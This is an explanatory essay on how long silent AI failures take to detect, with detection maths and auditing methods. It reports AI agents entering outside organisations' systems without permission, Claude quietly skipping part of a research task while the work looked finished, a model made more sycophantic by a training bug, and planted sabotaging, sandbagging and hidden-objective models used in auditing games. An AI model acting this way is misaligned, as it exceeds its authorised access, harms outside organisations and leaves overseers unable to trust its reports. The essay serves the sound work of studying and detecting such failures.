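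Ordinary use might never have revealed that the dataset was missing. Most people who chat with Claude don't write its system prompt, and companies that build products on it seldom write one that asks for help with crimes. With a harmless system prompt, a version trained without the dataset would have behaved much like one trained with it. The testers found the difference because they deliberately wrote prompts that few customers would write. It is not known how long the dataset was missing, but Anthropic found the problem before release.

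The second error affected an early stage of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic was training the model to admit to misbehaviour that had been written into its side of the conversation. Training should have rewarded only the admission, but a bug gave equal weight to everything on the model's side, so the model also learned to misbehave.

According to thezvi, the resulting model was about twice as likely as Mythos Preview at a comparable point to continue harmful behaviour that someone had started for it. It also became more sycophantic. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from a point before the faulty data. This error and the leaked reasoning were both in the training data, but only this error worsened the results of tests that Anthropic was already running.

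### Filters that were off for almost a year

Anthropic normally uses automatic filters to screen conversations with Claude for help with biological weapons. It also pays outside contractors to talk to the model and rate its answers. Some of this traffic was labeled as internal use, so the filters did not check it. thezvi reports that the gap lasted almost a year and involved about 50,000 people. The Next Web reports 133 million chats (*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

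The size of the group made no difference to detection, because most contractors would never have asked a question the filters should block. A few might have found the service better, because filters also block some harmless questions about biology. Only someone seeking dangerous help was likely to discover the gap, and that person would have had no reason to report it.

This is the longest of the AI cases with a known duration. It may not have been a regression, since the filters might never have covered this traffic.

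A failure without a visible symptom can be found within days. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to invent new kinds of training data that would make a model misbehave, so that they could study them. Claude improved existing methods but avoided inventing new ones, and it didn't clearly tell the researchers that it was refusing. The work looked finished to anyone who hadn't read it. The researchers discovered the refusal three days later, when someone read through the notebook containing the work.

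### Agents that nobody was watching

In 2026, AI agents run by Anthropic and OpenAI gained access to other organisations' systems without permission. These incidents are relevant because no user was in a position to report them. Nobody was reading along as the agents worked, and the people affected were outsiders who might not have known that an AI was responsible. The incidents did not result from updates that made a product worse, and several happened during the companies' own tests.

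Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July 2026. They dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In those tests, the models had open internet access 141,006 times when they should not have. thezvi points out that Anthropic noticed the cases only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records.

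The events at OpenAI were probably an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers this attack, which took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

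If Anthropic began its review after 20 July, it discovered its own cases between 20 and 30 July. The earliest case happened in April, so it had gone unnoticed for 81 to 120 days by then.

Anthropic later examined the case that worried it most, which involved Mythos 5, and quoted repeated statements in the model's reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. Anyone who had read that reasoning in time would have seen a reason to check. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its strongest agents, which suggests that it had not been monitoring many of them before.

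In another case, an OpenAI agent reportedly opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August, between 44 and 74 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

### Debian's predictable keys

A failure in older software went unnoticed for longer, and its dates are much better known. Debian is a free operating system based on Linux, and OpenSSL is a library that many programs use for encryption. In 2006, a testing tool warned Debian's developers that OpenSSL was reading memory that no program had filled in. The maintainer asked about the warnings on an OpenSSL mailing list, where one person who replied supported removing the lines that caused them. He removed two lines, one of which was unimportant, but the other mixed random data into the generator that OpenSSL used to make secret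 keys.

According to Debian's security advisory of 13 May 2008, the first affected version was uploaded on 17 September 2006. Luciano Bello, a Debian developer, discovered the fault on an unknown day before the advisory, so it went unnoticed for up to 604 days, or about 20 months.

Without the random data, almost the only thing that varied between keys was the process ID, the number the operating system gives each running program. The process ID normally had at most 32,768 possible values, so a given type of computer and key had only about that many possible keys, and an attacker could try them all.

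Nothing looked wrong because a predictable key still worked. It had the right length and format, messages encrypted with it decrypted correctly, and other computers accepted it. Its security depended on how many other keys the generator could have produced, which nobody can tell from looking at one key.

Comparing many keys could have revealed the flaw. If all 32,768 keys were equally likely, a collection of just 214 would have had an even chance of containing two identical keys, whereas a working generator would practically never repeat one. But people who generate a key have no reason to compare it with a stranger's, just as a user who gets a normal answer from an assistant has no reason to inspect thousands of other answers.

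Unlike a language model's reasoning, a secret key has an exact requirement, which is that nobody else can guess it. Once Debian knew the cause, it could list the weak keys and let people check their own. No such list exists for a model that has learned to leave things out of its reasoning. Anthropic can't calculate what Mythos Preview would have written if graders had never seen its thoughts, and could only estimate it by training another version.

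Debian's code was also public, so anyone could have found the missing line, whereas only employees and invited reviewers can examine how Anthropic or OpenAI trains a model. But the companies keep detailed records of training and use, which allowed OpenAI to search its past runs. Debian had no central record of the keys people had made.

In both cases, fixing the code did not undo the earlier damage. Debian's corrected software made strong keys, but every existing weak key stayed weak until its owner replaced it. Correcting the reward code does not change a model that has already finished training. The error's effects may also spread to new models, because developers train them partly on text from old ones. Anthropic used reasoning from earlier Claude models, mostly Opus 4.5, in the early training of Opus 4.6. Redwood Research warns that OpenAI's later models could inherit unreliable reasoning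 in this way.

### Why the lags differ

| Failure | Onset | Discovery | Disclosure | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debian generates predictable keys | 17 Sept 2006 | By 13 May 2008 | 13 May 2008 | Up to 604 days |
| Contractors' chats skip biological filters | Unknown | Unknown | Aug 2026 | Almost a year |
| Graders see Claude's reasoning (larger error) | Before 6 Feb 2026 | By 7 Apr 2026 | 7 Apr 2026 | Probably over 4 weeks |
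| Anthropic's agents enter outside systems | Apr 2026 | Probably 20 to 30 July | 30 July 2026 | 81 to 120 days |
| OpenAI's agent opens Medicare files | 18 June 2026 | Aug 2026 | 10 Sept 2026, to the government | 44 to 74 days |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 16 July 2026, by Hugging Face | 9 days |

These cases show that a failure without a visible symptom can go unnoticed for months or longer. The table can't be used to estimate how often that happens, because it includes only failures that someone has found.

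The companies also decide what to disclose. According to thezvi, a trust that oversees Anthropic could have asked for an outside review of the August risk report but did not. The Next Web reports that Anthropic instead gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything. The 24-minute check offers some protection against careless omissions, but Mythos 5 was checking an account of problems with its own training.

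The lags in the table also don't show how hard each failure was to find. If a company reviews its old records for the first time in July, a failure from April will show a lag of three months and one from the previous July a lag of a year, even if both are equally easy to spot. Anthropic found its agents' unauthorised acts in July because OpenAI had just had a serious incident. If that incident had happened in December, the same failures might have gone unnoticed for eight months.

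## What can find a failure that no user will notice?

A failure that no user will notice usually stays hidden until someone checks for it. The time to detection then depends on how often the company checks and how likely each check is to find the failure.

Suppose a company checks every T days, and each check has a probability p of finding the fault. The fault begins at a random moment between two checks, so the next check comes T/2 days later on average. The company needs 1/p checks on average, and each one after the first adds another T days. The mean delay is therefore

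T/2 + (1/p − 1)T = T(1/p − 1/2)

With weekly checks, the mean delay is 10.5 days if p is 0.5 and 136.5 days if p is 0.05. When p is 0.05, about 7% of faults go undetected through a year of weekly checks (0.95⁵²). When p is this small, doubling p shortens the delay about as much as checking twice as often.

The formula assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that missing a fault this week doesn't make the company more likely to miss it next week. This assumption fails if the company runs the same 50 test questions every week. Suppose the test always finds one half of all possible faults and never finds the other half. The average p is 0.5, but the mean delay is 3.5 days for the faults the test can find, and the company will never find the others without a different kind of check, however often it runs this one.

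### What each kind of check can reach

| Check | Faults it can find | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare output probabilities with a reference implementation | Serving faults, such as wrong sampling or numerical errors | Training errors, because both copies use the same weights |
| Test specific behaviours after every change | Known risks, such as obeying harmful system prompts | Behaviour that nobody thought to test, or that needs an unknown trigger |
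| Audit training data, rewards and configuration | Errors that leave the answers looking normal | Bugs in software whose settings are correct |

**Reference comparison.** A reference implementation is a second copy of the serving software that the company trusts. The two copies' outputs won't match exactly even when both work, because rounding errors depend on the hardware and on what else the server is processing. Karvonen's team cites an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always picking the most probable token, and gave 80 different answers.

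*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check a server's answers against a reference copy of the model even when the server picks tokens at random. A server can make a random pick by adding noise to each token's score and taking the token with the highest total. A company that knows the seed, the number that determines the noise, can recreate the same noise. It then runs the finished answer through the reference copy and measures how far each token's total falls below that of the token the reference would have picked.

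Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 96% and "the" has 2%. On the logarithmic scale of the scores, "Paris" leads by 3.9. If the noise adds 0.3 to "Paris" and 0.8 to "the", "Paris" still leads by 3.4. If a server writes "the" anyway, the error is far too large to be caused by rounding.

In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when nothing was wrong. Using 300 tokens, the method could tell the original model from one whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits each, with an AUC above 0.999. AUC is the chance that a test scores a faulty system higher than a healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Smaller faults were harder to find. For one model, differences between graphics chips partly hid a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

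*MemVanta* (2026), which describes software for running compressed models on ordinary processors, lists other faults that such comparisons can reveal, including compression bugs and mismatched tokenizers, which split text into tokens. A comparison might also have exposed the bug that dropped Claude's most probable token in 2025, if the reference copy did not have it too.

A company can write a **behaviour test** for each known risk and run it after every change. This is how testers found the effect of the dataset missing from Claude Opus 4's training. AI agents can now write many of these tests. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent's tests distinguished models with a planted behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

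A test can miss a behaviour completely if the behaviour needs a trigger that the test doesn't include. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. One of them, in that case, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. The researchers tried ten ways of provoking the behaviour without the trigger and collected 100 answers per model for each method. The models misbehaved no more often than healthy ones, so repeating these tests every week would not have helped.

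**Training and configuration audits.** Some errors are easier to find in a company's records than in its model's answers. OpenAI's scan of past training runs found such errors, and Redwood Research hopes the same system will prevent new ones. A configuration audit could compare a list of every type of traffic with a list of the types that the safety filters cover. Anthropic's unfiltered contractor chats would have appeared only on the first list.

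If people read training episodes, p depends on how many they read. For the error that affected 0.2% of Opus 4.6's episodes, a random sample of 100 gives a p of 18%. With a new sample every week, the mean delay is 35 days. With weekly samples of 1,500, p is 95% and the mean delay is about four days. The independence assumption is reasonable here because each sample is new. But readers can miss an error in an episode they read, which lowers p.

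### Detecting changes from outside

Customers can check whether a model's output has changed, even though they can't inspect the company's training records or serving software. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. The values vary slightly between requests, so they average them over several requests and compare the averages from two periods. To see whether chance could explain the difference, they pool the two sets of results and repeatedly split them at random.

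They tested this method on 290 altered versions of five small models. It could detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, which in this test meant training on a single example. It cost about a thousandth as much as the older methods.

Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, returned these probabilities. (An endpoint is one provider's version of one model.) *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the tokens. It looks for prompts where the two most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities, because even a tiny change to the model can then change which one it outputs.

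For example, suppose a model answers each of five such prompts with either of two tokens equally often, and an update makes it always give the same answer to a given prompt. The researchers send each prompt three times. An unchanged model would give three identical answers to every prompt in only about one in 1,000 checks (1/4⁵).

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
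| Near-tied prompts | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Statistical comparison of longer answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The figures for near-tied prompts come from a later test on more models, so the AUCs are not strictly comparable.

Both teams also monitored commercial services. The 2025 study checked 189 endpoints hourly over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details. The 2026 study checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One provider recorded in its public log that it had replaced one of these models with a different one.

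A developer could run the same check on its own service and treat a change on a day without a planned update as a warning. But the check shows only that something changed, not whether the change did harm. After a planned update it would raise an alarm anyway, so it could not reveal an accidental error in the new model's training.

Faults that affect few requests are also hard to catch this way. When Claude's 2025 misrouting affected 0.8% of requests, 24 hourly requests would have had only about an 18% chance of including a misrouted one (1 − 0.992²⁴). A safety filter that runs separately from the model could fail without changing the answer to "x".

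### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Researchers measure how well auditors can find an unknown problem by planting one in a model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes an "auditing game" that Anthropic ran in 2025. One group trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and not to reveal this objective. Other teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

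*Split Personality Training* (2026) explains that the biases were fictional, so outsiders could not recognise them from the model's answers. For example, the model recommended bottled water too often, but nobody would find a single recommendation suspicious.

The teams' methods included testing the model's behaviour, examining its internal activity and searching its training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. This supports auditing data as well as behaviour, but with only four teams, skill or luck could also explain the difference.

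People can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first attempt. Anthropic therefore gave the game to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. If their attempts had been independent, four agents would have had a 43% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.87⁴). The agents may have tended to miss the same clues, or combining their findings may have discarded some correct answers.

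These rates may be too high for other models, because Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents. In a different test, an agent that held hundreds of conversations with each model found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the transcripts.

AuditBench is a larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An agent investigates a model until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses, and succeeds if any is right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text instead of as a chat.

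One hidden behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. In one set of models, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 15 of 16 with a tool that forced the model to begin its answers with chosen words. The table converts these rates into delays, assuming one search a week.

| Search | Success rate | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| All models, chat alone | 35.5% | 16 days |
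| All models, best tool | 58.0% | 9 days |
| Scepticism about AI laws, chat alone | 1 in 16 | 109 days |
| Scepticism about AI laws, forced openings | 15 in 16 | 4 days |

The delays for all models are too optimistic, because they are based on an average success rate and the agent almost never finds some behaviours. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better.

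Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors tried to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately performing worse than they could. Auditors who could only query the models and read their answers could not identify them.

Anthropic has also tested the audit it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which reviewed the results. He correctly identified all five within the two hours allowed.

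The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The test was fairly easy because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, although the harmless models made it harder by misbehaving more than Anthropic's released models do.

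### Estimating how many faults remain

A company can also plant faults in its own systems to measure how well its checks catch them. For example, it could show the model's reasoning to the grader in a test run, without telling the auditors, and see whether they find the error. Programmers used this technique in the 1970s to estimate how many bugs remained in their code.

Suppose a company plants 20 faults and its staff find 12 of them, or 60%, along with 9 real ones. If they also found 60% of the real faults, there are 9/0.6 = 15 real faults, and 6 are still hidden. The 60% is also an estimate of p, and at that value weekly checks would find a fault after a mean delay of about eight days.

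With only 20 planted faults, the estimate is rough. Finding 12 of them is consistent with a true success rate of about 36% to 81%, which would mean between 11 and 25 real faults.

A larger sample would not help if planted faults are easier to find than real ones. If staff find 60% of the planted faults but only 30% of the real ones, there are 30 real faults and 21 are still hidden, over three times as many as estimated. Planted faults may well be easier to find, because people plant the kinds of fault they already know about. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that a behaviour planted with a small amount of extra training may leave clearer traces than a problem that develops during ordinary training.

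Their results show that the method of planting can matter a lot. Averaged across tools, agents found the hidden behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. They found it in only 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned it from example conversations and was then trained more strictly not to confess. If a company had found 9 real faults, the first rate would imply about 18 in total and the second about 41. A company should therefore plant faults in several ways and use the lowest success rate as the safest guide, though real faults could be even harder to find.

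### Objections to auditing

The most practical objection to audits is that, as Anthropic wrote, they require a lot of researchers' time and people may not keep up as the number of models grows. Agents can do much of the searching, but the saboteur test shows that someone still has to read the most suspicious results.

A company can also find common errors much sooner, with no extra reading, by checking small samples often instead of large samples rarely. Reading 100 random episodes a week takes as much work as reading about 430 a month. For an error that affects 8% of episodes, the mean delay before detection is about 3.5 days with the weekly schedule and 15 with the monthly one. For an error that affects 0.2%, it is 35 days with the weekly schedule and 37 with the monthly one.

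Anthropic points out that models may also recognise an audit as a test and behave better during it. Companies should therefore check training records as well as behaviour.

A harder objection is that audits find only what someone thought to look for. Reading random records helps, because a reader can notice a problem without having predicted it. That is how Anthropic's researchers found that Claude had quietly avoided part of an experiment.

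Kane and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require the auditor to guess the trigger. They train a small part of the model, often 3% to 10% of its adjustable numbers, on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has a hidden form of the behaviour learns to show it more readily than one that doesn't. They tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a public model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training 5% of the numbers in a small add-on to the model produced 64% as much of this behaviour as training all of them. For two behaviours the model was not known to have, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero.

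The auditor still has to suspect the right kind of behaviour, but a rough guess may be enough. In seven AuditBench models, the method worked with examples that were only related to the hidden behaviour. For the model that was sceptical of AI laws, the examples dismissed a company's internal safety checks and argued for releasing powerful models quickly. But the researchers chose models that clearly showed their hidden behaviour, and they have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.
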